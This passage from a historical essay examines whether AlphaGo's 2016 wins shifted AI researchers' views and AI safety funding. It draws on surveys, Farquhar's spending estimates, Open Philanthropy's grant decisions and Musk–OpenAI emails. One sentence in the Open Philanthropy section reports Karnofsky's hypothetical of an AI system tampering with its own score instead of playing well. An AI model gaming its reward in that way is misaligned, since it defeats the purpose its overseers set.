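Yudkowsky replied that anyone can find a trend line afterwards, and that he did not recall the field announcing a year in advance that it would beat the professionals. Elsewhere in the exchange, Christiano and colleagues record Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. He said the January announcement had shocked him more than Lee's defeat, and that AlphaGo Zero had been a milder surprise. Although he had called the January news a sign of short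 timelines, he did not expect AlphaGo to beat Lee in March, because he had accepted what he remembered as the superforecasters' 20 percent chance of a win. He may have been thinking of their forecast for any win over a professional in 2016.

Christiano was also worried about AI risk. He told Yudkowsky that the basic difficulty of making AI do what people intend was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", meaning it hardly depends on how suddenly AI improves. Sudden progress would mainly make it more useful to prepare early. If he is right, whether someone has good reason to worry about AI depends little on whether they understood AlphaGo correctly.

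### What other researchers told FLI

FLI's writer Ariel Conn asked several AI researchers for comments during and just after the match. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) quotes three of them after the first game. The computer scientist Bart Selman said that progress in AI was "clearly accelerating" and praised the combination of deep learning with older search methods. Francesca Rossi of IBM hoped the same techniques would help people and machines cooperate on real problems, and noted that life is more complex than Go. Stuart Russell was most impressed that AlphaGo could judge positions better than any earlier program even without looking ahead.

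*AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) reports that after the match Russell saw nothing "radically new" in AlphaGo's design. Its neural networks, tree search and learning from rewards all went back decades. Researchers had assumed that these methods would not be enough for Go, and that a strong program would have to break the board into parts, analyse each one and combine the results, as people do. Russell had hoped for such a program, because an AI acting in the real world would probably need the same ability. AlphaGo won without it. Russell concluded that existing techniques "may be more powerful than we thought", and said he was glad the score wasn't 5–0. But the win brought no progress on the problem he most wanted solved.

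Victoria Krakovna likewise thought AI was moving faster than expected. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. During the match, Yudkowsky joked on Twitter that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to overpopulating it. Ng seems not to have changed his mind, since a week after the match Conn still listed him among researchers who worried about jobs and not humanity's survival.

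Russell had signed the warning of May 2014 and Krakovna had helped to start FLI, so both were concerned about AI risk before AlphaGo. Ng's lack of concern also came before it. Selman and Rossi commented on the technology and didn't mention catastrophe. But FLI chose whom to ask, and most of these few people had already taken public positions, which made them less likely to change their minds. Conn probably wouldn't have asked a researcher who first began to worry in March 2016.

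### The 2016 survey of researchers

A 2016 survey reached far more of the field, with responses from 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran it with three colleagues. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), dated June, gives the questions. One compares the number of practice games AlphaGo played with the number Lee Sedol had played in his life, so the survey was almost certainly conducted after the January announcement.

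Grace and colleagues asked when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was a 50 percent chance by 2057. Earlier surveys had medians between 2035 and 2050. On the face of it, researchers after AlphaGo expected human-level AI to arrive later than researchers before it had, which is the opposite of what the capability explanation predicts.

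AI Impacts found this surprising and suspected the wording. Its researchers had made the definition stricter because they feared that people in earlier surveys had imagined a fairly low level of ability. The surveys also polled different people, and those who choose to work on general AI probably expect it sooner than machine learning researchers as a whole. Even within the 2016 sample, the answers depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues put the question:

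| What machines can do | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Drive trucks | 10 | 75% |
| Perform surgery | 30 | 20% |
| Do AI research | 50 | 1% |
| Do every human occupation | 90 | 0.01% |
| Do every task | 40 | 10% |

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task fifty years before they could do every occupation, which is inconsistent because every occupation consists of tasks. Asking for a probability instead of a date also changed the result. People asked when the chance of an event would reach 50 percent typically named a year 40 years away, while people asked for the chance of the same event within 40 years typically said 30 percent. Forecasts also varied by where researchers had studied, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

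These differences are larger than the gap between 2057 and the earlier medians, so the survey can't show whether AlphaGo changed researchers' timelines. That would have required asking the same people the same question in December 2015 and again in April 2016. The 2057 date is useful only as a record of opinion in 2016, since AI has progressed rapidly in the ten years since.

Two thirds of respondents thought AI risk, as Russell describes it, was at least a moderately important problem. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11 percent thought the field already gave safety too much priority. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Many ordinary researchers therefore took AI risk seriously within months of AlphaGo's victory, but there are no earlier figures for comparison, so their concern could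 owe as much to the 2015 open letter as to the Go match.

### No fire alarm

In October 2017, days before his post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay that tried to explain why results like AlphaGo's don't lead people to act. MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted 10 percent of the time. He argued that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for going. He predicted that nothing short of general AI would have that effect, because after any impressive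 result people can say that the task was easier than they had thought.

AlphaGo was one of his examples. He still believed it had shown that existing techniques were more general than expected, but he now wrote, more cautiously than in his January 2016 post, that nobody knew whether a win at Go meant human-level AI within ten years. He could consistently see AlphaGo as a sign while believing that people would never all accept it as one.

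Much of what happened in 2016 fits Yudkowsky's essay. LessWrong readers compared AlphaGo to chess programs, and the White House's advisers warned against inferring general ability from success at one task. But Yudkowsky wrote the essay after these events, so they do not test his theory. South Korea's response fits the theory less well. AlphaGo worked very much like an alarm there, because Koreans already agreed that falling behind in an industry was bad. A single AI result can apparently make action acceptable when people already agree on the danger.

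Yudkowsky also concedes in the essay that social change is possible by other means. He mentions Bostrom's book, Musk's tweets about it and Russell's public support, which he says made concern about AI more respectable. All three began before AlphaGo. His account is close to the ideas explanation. As a co-founder of MIRI, he had an interest in persuading people not to wait for more evidence.

Hanson gives another reason for staying calm. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says people should wait until most problems "show themselves in a substantial form", though he allows for exceptions. Researchers who agreed might have ignored AlphaGo because they thought they could learn little from Go, not because they feared embarrassment. The survey by Grace and colleagues offers some support for both explanations. Researchers expected human-level AI to be decades away, which gave them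 a reason not to hurry. But nearly half wanted more safety research, and Grace and colleagues noted that public statements alone could not show how widespread such support was.

Yudkowsky also recalled that in MIRI's early years, people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later, while those who had already given tended to give again. If donors in general behave like that, most of the money for safety work after AlphaGo should have come from people who were already funding it.

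## Safety funding from 2014 to 2017

Funding records are a partial check on Yudkowsky's observation about donors. They can also help date the funding decisions, which matters more here than when the money was spent.

### What the field spent

Seb Farquhar estimated yearly spending on AI safety in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a February 2017 guest post for AI Impacts.

| Year | Spending | Rise on the year before | Growth factor |
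|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.53 million | 1.9 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $3.28 million | 2.0 |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $3.94 million | 1.6 |

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the share of its budget that went to reducing this risk. In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute accounted for almost all the money. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. Many of these must have been FLI grantees, since FLI had funded 37 projects.

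He left out policy work on near-term AI and computer science research done for other reasons on related problems, such as how to verify that a program does what it should. The 2014–2015 wave may also have contributed to some of that work. Open Philanthropy reported in April 2017 that Stuart Russell had pressed for wording like FLI's in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. An official there had contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter. The table doesn't include public funding of this kind.

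The company figures are rough guesses. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety and assumed that each full-time person cost $300,000 a year. By his estimate, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. Several people had moved to companies from nonprofits and universities. In these figures, a researcher who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, perhaps while doing the same work.

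Safety funding grew by almost the same factor in 2016 as in 2015, although the rise in dollars was twice as large. The growth factor is the better guide, because a field that doubles every year has larger dollar rises each year without any new cause. If Farquhar's figure for 2015 were $3.39 million instead of $3.28 million, both factors would be 1.94. The difference would pay one company researcher for about four months, and is far smaller than the likely error in the estimates. Only one growth factor predates AlphaGo, which is too little to establish what normal growth looked like.

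The forecast drop to 1.6 in 2017 isn't good evidence of a slowdown either. Another doubling would have required $13.1 million. Farquhar called his forecast "a very loose guess", and it left out FLI's next round of grants and a planned centre in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio. A month after he published it, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $10 million a year.

### Which decisions paid for the 2016 increase

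Farquhar tried to count money when people did the work it paid for. Much of the spending in 2016 therefore came from earlier decisions, and the largest of these was FLI's first grant round, announced in July 2015. He assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent of their money in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Taking the round as $7 million:

rise in spending from 2015 to 2016: 6.56 − 3.28 = $3.28 million

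FLI money spent in 2016: 0.37 × 7.0 = $2.59 million

everything else: 3.28 − 2.59 = $0.69 million

On these figures, FLI had awarded almost four fifths of the increase three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

Farquhar listed the Oxford–Cambridge policy centre under the Future of Humanity Institute, so the centre's $1.5 million may not have followed the same schedule. Without it, FLI's part of the increase is 0.37 × 5.5 = $2.04 million, or 62 percent. This is probably the safer figure, because Farquhar found that budgets for strategy work grew by only about 20 percent in 2016, which leaves little room for spending by a large new centre. Whatever the centre did spend that year still came from an award made in July 2015.

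The award total is known precisely enough for this purpose. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) confirms that only Musk and Open Philanthropy paid into the round, so the total cannot have exceeded $7.19 million. FLI later put it at $6.5 million. Across this range, FLI accounts for 73 to 81 percent of the increase with the centre, and 56 to 64 percent without it.

The spending schedule is the weaker assumption. Farquhar based it on aggregate data and shifted it to allow for money that "usually takes several months" to pass through a university. Musk's equal yearly instalments provide one independent check, since a third a year is close to 37 percent. But FLI had scheduled its first payments for September 2015, and some grantees may have started work at once. If all of them had spent evenly over three years from that date, they would have spent $0.78 million in 2015 and $2.33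 million in 2016, and FLI's contribution to the rise would fall to about $1.56 million. The total rise would also fall, to $2.24 million, because spending in 2015 would have been higher than Farquhar estimated, so FLI would still account for 69 percent of the rise.

The $0.69 million for everything else is the same under either schedule, because moving FLI's money between years doesn't change what anyone else spent. It does depend on how much of the FLI round Farquhar counted as AI safety. He may have left out the projects on jobs and autonomous weapons. If he counted less than about $4.4 million of the round, FLI's money would account for less than half of the increase.

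Apart from FLI's grants, the field grew by between 21 and 38 percent in 2016, compared with 87 percent the year before. Part of the 2016 growth was also planned in advance. When MIRI (2016) announced a grant from Open Philanthropy that September, it said the money would help it continue the plans from its summer and winter 2015 fundraisers, which included doubling its research team again.

Spending lags too far behind decisions for these figures to show whether AlphaGo affected funders. Counting awards gives a very different picture. FLI awarded about $7 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy alone approved about $11 million in 2016, more than the whole field spent that year, and then $30 million for OpenAI in March 2017. On that basis safety funding took off soon after the Seoul match. (Counting the whole of the Leverhulme Trust's broader grant to Cambridge would make 2015 a bigger year than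 2016.)

Most of the apparent take-off comes from one foundation, so the question becomes why that foundation decided to spend the money.

### How Open Philanthropy reached its decision

Open Philanthropy was at the time a joint project of Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and GiveWell (a charity evaluator Karnofsky had co-founded). In an account he wrote for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky says he began to change his mind in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and started meeting people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no specific objections to the arguments about AI risk, but mostly ignored them or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious.

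The foundation began its brief investigation in January 2014. Over the next four months, its staff interviewed the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, and Russell to learn why the field had paid so little attention to AI risk. In June, Karnofsky wrote that the explanation was probably a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". If so, he hoped to make AI risk a priority.

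That was a month before *Superintelligence* came out, which complicates his later statement that the book's reception moved him most. By June he already leaned towards the conclusion, and the reception seems to have given him the confidence to act on it. He says that public figures praised the book, that Russell agreed there was a real problem in giving machines the right values, and that the critics' arguments did not persuade him. His friends in AI told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, which suggested that experts had not already considered and rejected the arguments. He also notes that no researcher defended his main objection, that future AI would be a tool and not an agent.

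Karnofsky was more careful than Musk about the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. He thought it too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, and relied more on reports from the two people he had sent to the conference. In its August 2015 cause report, his foundation argued that if the signatories did support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. It also found reason for concern if they had signed without thinking about it, since people well placed to examine the issue were failing to do so. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but together they meant that almost any explanation of the signatures would have added to the foundation's concern.

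Open Philanthropy's first large commitment was to FLI's grant round. By about May 2015, its staff had read the first proposals and decided that FLI would have to reject good ones with only Musk's $6 million, so they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the cut-off before its contribution. It also had some influence over which projects were chosen. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first stage. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

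The foundation then hired Daniel Dewey on contract to survey the whole field. Dewey was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who had helped FLI run the competition, and he later became the foundation's programme officer for AI risk. On 29 April 2016, six weeks after the Seoul match, Karnofsky named AI risk a major priority for the year in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would each give it significant time. Karnofsky gave this commitment as one reason for setting no goal for scientific research that year.

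A week later, Karnofsky argued for the decision using the foundation's three usual criteria: importance, neglectedness and tractability. He considered the field neglected partly because Musk was now putting his effort and much of his money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Tractability had long been his main doubt, because he had assumed that current safety work would be useless for future AI built with very different methods. He changed his mind because he now thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers had convinced him that there were technical problems worth starting on. As an example of such a problem, he wrote that a more capable system like DeepMind's Atari player might learn to tamper with its own score instead of playing well.

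### The case that AI progress influenced the decision

Karnofsky's May 2016 background post, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, listed AlphaGo as recent progress even though he called its surprise "debatable". Dewey compiled the list using the technical advisers' judgment of what had impressed or surprised academic AI researchers. He left out self-driving cars and IBM's *Jeopardy!* winner because they mainly impressed other people. AlphaGo's inclusion shows that the foundation treated it as evidence.

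AlphaGo's victory seems to have been a small part of the evidence for Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The estimate rested mostly on discussions with Amodei and two other young researchers, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three colleagues listed kinds of human reasoning that machines could not do, and asked what it might take to solve each one. The list did not look especially long. Many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the advisers' estimates pointed to a chance of 10 percent or more.

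Karnofsky also described what would have lowered his estimate: a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, more pessimistic advisers, expert surveys with much later dates, or signs that computers were still decades away from the processing power of a brain. A defeat for AlphaGo in Seoul would not have changed any of these directly, although it might have made the advisers less optimistic.

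The stronger evidence for the capability explanation concerns AI progress in general. In the September 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky writes that he had once supposed people would be able to look inside an advanced AI and follow its reasoning. The excitement about deep learning, which also changed his mind about agents, made that seem much less likely, because nobody could easily interpret what a large neural network had learned. New results therefore affected his view of how dangerous AI might be as well as how soon it might arrive.

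His timelines also shortened in 2015, which helped overcome his doubts about tractability and raised the priority he gave to AI. Progress in AI can therefore reasonably be credited with part of the decision. All of this is consistent with the reply that earlier capability news had already had its effect by the time AlphaGo became public.

Karnofsky's September account doesn't mention AlphaGo, and neither does the shorter version published in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016). This omission is weaker evidence than it first appears, because most of the account explains how he came to believe, by early 2015, that the risk was real. AlphaGo could have influenced his later decision to make the risk a top priority, but he covers that decision in only a few sentences.

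AlphaGo could also have influenced Karnofsky without his noticing. In the two months before the May announcement, his team asked 35 AI researchers to discuss its plans, making a particular effort to include sceptics, and spoke to 25 of them during and just after the Seoul match. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected and became slightly more positive about the cause. If the match had made researchers more willing to take advanced AI seriously, Karnofsky would have seen it, and reported it, as expert agreement. But the effect on the decision was probably small, because he was already consulting them about a plan and some prominent researchers he suspected were sceptical refused to talk.

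Karnofsky's social circle may have mattered more than any of this. He had become more positive about effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members had worried about AI risk for years. His three main technical advisers were friends he had met through GiveWell and the movement. Beckstead had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and another colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, had been MIRI's executive director. Karnofsky named an "echo chamber" as one of the risks of the decision. People with those connections would have kept hearing the arguments about AI risk even if AlphaGo had lost.

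### Was AI already a priority before 27 January 2016?

The plan for 2016 appeared after the match, so going by the dates alone, AlphaGo could have caused it. The best evidence against this is *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky 2015), which was published on 17 September 2015, about three weeks before AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui.

In it he wrote that the foundation had "raised the priority of this cause" since supporting FLI's grants. Its top priorities in global catastrophic risks for the next six months were to investigate AI risk further, consider a full-time hire for it, and find someone to lead work on biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons). It had already begun working with a contractor who might take the AI job. He said interest in the field and the number of projects were growing quickly, so the area might now need a specialist, whereas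 six months earlier he had thought there was too little going on to occupy one.

Karnofsky hoped to settle the hiring questions within six months, by 17 March 2016. The last game in Seoul was on 15 March, so a decision about AI was due that week whoever won. He also expected that by then most of the foundation's work on global catastrophic risks would be recommending grants, after a year spent mainly on hiring and choosing causes. He had therefore planned the shift towards making grants before AlphaGo had played a professional.

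The plan's late publication can also be explained without AlphaGo's victory. On 23 February 2016, two weeks before the first game, Open Philanthropy announced that its annual review and plan would be delayed. The Seoul match therefore can't have caused the delay, though the notice came four weeks after the January announcement.

But Karnofsky committed to much less in the September update than he did in April. He still wrote "if we do prioritize this area" and gave biosecurity equal standing. He didn't say, as he did in April, that AI would take more senior staff time than any other cause. He attributed that April judgment to investigations "over the last few months", a period that may well include both of AlphaGo's announcements. GiveWell's page on the FLI grant describes AI risk as a priority cause from March 2015, but a month after that page appeared, Karnofsky wrote that in March the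 foundation had not yet decided how to rank it. His account is more detailed and less flattering to the foundation, so it is probably more accurate.

The documents show that Open Philanthropy was seriously considering a full-time AI programme, and had a timetable for deciding, before any AlphaGo news. They do not show whether it would have made AI its largest commitment of staff time without that news. AlphaGo might have made Open Philanthropy confident in a decision it was already likely to make, and none of the published explanations could rule that out.

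### The grants to Berkeley, OpenAI and others

In April 2016 Karnofsky set targets of at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. He set none for AI and warned that there might not be many large grants to make. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that the year's total was about $11 million. If the capability explanation is right, awards after March 2016 should have exceeded what funders had already planned, but in this case there was no planned figure to compare them with.

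The foundation's other causes offer a rough comparison. Its total grants rose at least fivefold, from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, while AI grants rose about ninefold, from $1.19 million. A fivefold rise would have brought AI grants to about $5.9 million, so the shift towards AI in particular accounts for perhaps $5 million. AlphaGo had nothing to do with the grants for biosecurity (more than $21 million), criminal justice (about $20 million) or farm animals (about $15 million). The foundation had just finished hiring and was starting to spend. AI received the least money of its four main causes, though it took the most time from senior staff.

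| Recipient | Awarded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.56 million over five years |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2016 | $2.4 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2016 | About $2 million |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |

About half of the 2016 money went to Berkeley, where Russell was to lead the new centre. Good Ventures dates the award to August 2016. Open Philanthropy said an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field of research and make it easier for researchers to learn about and work on the subject. This followed the strategy Karnofsky had described in May of supporting a field's growth over many years. Russell was also an obvious choice by then. The foundation had interviewed him in February 2014, his agreement with Bostrom had helped change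 Karnofsky's mind, and he had already won one of FLI's grants. Spread over five years, the award comes to about $1.1 million a year, so very little of it can have appeared in the 2016 spending figures.

The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI had made up nearly the whole field in 2014. Montreal was the newest direction, because Bengio's institute was a leading centre of deep learning. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said the grants were meant to have experts ready in case transformative AI came early. He argued that PhD students were a good investment even on short timelines, because they already had most of the skills they needed.

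Dewey also reported that, since the announcement of May 2016, "We haven't seen a lot of other funders jumping into this space". He had thought it quite possible that the growing attention to advanced AI would draw many of them in. As a funder, he had some reason to describe the cause as neglected, but he was well placed to know, since new funders would probably have come to him for advice. Possible exceptions included a $27 million centre at the MIT Media Lab, which Farquhar mentions and which was announced early in 2017 with plans that were still unclear, and companies that were hiring safety researchers. Still, the capability explanation predicts new funders after March 2016, and a year later Dewey, whose job was to watch for them, had seen few. Yudkowsky's experience with MIRI's donors would suggest roughly the same result.

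The OpenAI grant was nearly three times the size of all the foundation's 2016 AI grants combined. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this role and less from the research the grant would fund. It said that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety (quoted in the discussion of Hoffman (2017), *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*).

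It is hard to say how much of the $30 million counts as safety funding, because the grant was for general support and Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* notes that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI itself. A chart of safety funding that includes the full sum will show a steep rise a year after AlphaGo, but much of that increase probably paid for making AI more capable. Progress in AI also played a larger role in the reason for this grant than in the reason for the Berkeley grant. A seat on OpenAI's board was worth $30 million only if OpenAI had a serious chance of building very powerful AI, and Karnofsky is unlikely to have believed that of a laboratory just over a year old if the field had not been advancing.

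## OpenAI and DeepMind in 2016

People trying to build advanced AI were the best placed to react to AlphaGo. They could judge the result without relying on journalists, and a company can decide in an afternoon to spend more, whereas Open Philanthropy took more than a year to choose a cause. OpenAI is the best-documented case because Musk, one of its founders, later sued the company, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public.

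### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

Sam Altman emailed Musk about AI on 25 May 2015, more than four months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). In a blog post that February, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and recommended Bostrom's book.

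A month later, Altman proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Under his proposal, five people would decide how to use the technology. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists them as Altman, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

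In his emails that autumn, Musk expressed both fear of AI and hostility to DeepMind. In November he suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also wrote that AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence and that, if he really believed this, "action should follow belief".

AlphaGo can't have prompted a plan that Altman and Musk agreed on in June 2015, but it could have influenced one founder's decision to join. Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to lead OpenAI's research, co-wrote the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo, which DeepMind had submitted a month before OpenAI's launch. Musk later testified that Sutskever changed his mind several times before leaving. Nobody has said whether AlphaGo affected his decision, and its success could just as well have been a reason to stay at Google.

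OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. The figure was partly for show. Co-founder Greg Brockman had drafted the announcement with $100 million in mind, but Elon Musk, another co-founder, told him on 22 November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Musk promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

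Musk paid far less than that. According to The Verge, he paid $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* gives his total for 2016 to 2020 as $38,191,066. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised more than $90 million from everyone else, so donors had paid roughly an eighth of the $1 billion pledge. The founders had said in their announcement that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that money in the first few years.

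### The emails of February 2016

Musk wrote his most agitated emails about DeepMind within a month of the January announcement and before the Seoul match. On 19 February, in an exchange that OpenAI (2024) published, he told Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind increases every year". He thought the chance would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, but might not pass 50 percent. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in six to nine months so that talented people would notice.

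Two days later Brockman asked Musk about pay. OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, and one promising candidate at Facebook was worried about taking a large pay cut. Musk told Brockman to offer more. He wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and added that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*).

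The published text of these emails doesn't mention AlphaGo or Go. Musk comes closest when he writes that DeepMind's researchers "are obviously making major progress". He wrote this 26 days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first major result, so he very likely had AlphaGo partly in mind, but the reasons he gives are DeepMind's resources and the talent of its staff. Sutskever, who had worked on AlphaGo, replied to the first email that researchers still lacked "key ideas". He listed learning without labelled examples, applying old lessons to new tasks, and language as unsolved problems.

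The lack of any mention of AlphaGo shouldn't carry too much weight. OpenAI blacked out two passages of the 19 February email, and either could mention AlphaGo. Lawyers also chose which emails to use in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and an email in which Musk only worried about Go would have been little use to either side.

But Musk did name specific results when they mattered to him. On 11 August 2017, the night OpenAI's program beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, he wrote to his co-founders, "This is the triggering event", and called for the next step in turning OpenAI into a company. In December 2018 he told Altman that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, and linked to an article about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess.

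Musk congratulated DeepMind on Twitter during the Seoul match and wrote that many experts had thought such a win was ten years away. Six weeks later, a reporter asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears of AI "hysterical". Musk cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay rather than Lee's defeat, which would have been an obvious example. Users had taught Tay to post racist remarks within a day of its release in March, and Musk said this showed how quickly AI could turn "incredibly negative".

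Comparing the February emails with earlier ones gives a better idea of what had changed.

| | Before 27 January 2016 | February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk on DeepMind | "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" | "one mind to rule the world philosophy" |
| Musk on recruiting | "absolute top priority 24/7" | "Whatever it takes" |
| Researchers' pay | Founding team gets a $100,000 raise the day after the launch | Musk tells Brockman to offer more |
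| Money | $1 billion pledged | Donors begin to settle on about $35 million a year |

The bidding war for researchers had begun by 11 December, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. Musk's dislike of DeepMind was older. His February emails are more anxious than the earlier ones, and they are the first public ones in which he puts a number on DeepMind's chances. AlphaGo may well explain why he became more anxious, but it explains little about what he decided to do.

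If AlphaGo's victory affected spending, it most likely did so through OpenAI's budget. In an email chain that began in February, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had budgeted, because of salaries in the field and "the speed at which you want to grow". Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with Altman contributing $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. If AlphaGo made Musk want OpenAI to grow faster, it affected this plan. But the plan came to $105 million over three years, about a tenth of what the founders had already pledged, so at most AlphaGo brought forward money that Musk had promised in 2015.

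### Safety or a race

Even if AlphaGo did add something to that budget, it would be hard to call the extra money safety funding, since OpenAI's main business was building AI. Its 2016 tax return lists 52 employees and mentions a safety team as one of several accomplishments, alongside research papers and a software toolkit for training AI. Musk had given $10 million to FLI's entire grant programme. He now agreed to give OpenAI $20 million a year, and he wanted a result from it within months that would impress researchers.

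OpenAI's founders feared that one company or person would control the first very powerful AI, and they thought the remedy was to build it themselves and share it widely. On 21 March 2016, six days after the Seoul match ended, Brockman sent Musk answers he had prepared for a *Wired* article. He wrote that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk approved the answers, which were consistent with what Altman had proposed in June 2015.

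In an email to Musk on 2 January 2016, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Hassabis wrote that giving AI research away was no cure for the safety problem and "may increase the risk to the world". He linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever sent the others a summary of its argument, which was that if AI suddenly became very powerful, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computers to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such AI, but that sharing everything was right in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever.

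At the time of that exchange, Hassabis had known about AlphaGo's win over Fan for nearly three months. Musk presumably hadn't heard about it, but the two were already arguing about catastrophe because of a blog essay. Both still kept building AI, and news of a rival's progress then gave Musk a reason to build faster, because he was afraid of who would succeed first.

Musk's spending complicates the comparison with South Korea. The government there may have put its money into building AI because it had neither the arguments about catastrophe nor a list of safety projects to fund. Musk had both, and he too put more of his money into building AI than into safety. His beliefs about the remedy seem to have mattered more than his knowledge of the arguments. Someone who thinks that nobody can stop AI, and that the outcome depends on who builds it, will respond to alarming news by hiring engineers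 to build it.

In July 2026 Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. He now thinks the effort may have sped up the race he wanted to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### What witnesses said at the 2026 trial

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, but The New York Times placed it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had agreed to Altman's plan. If the newspaper is right, the insult may have strengthened Musk's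 resolve but can't have given him the idea. Both dates are before AlphaGo first played a professional.

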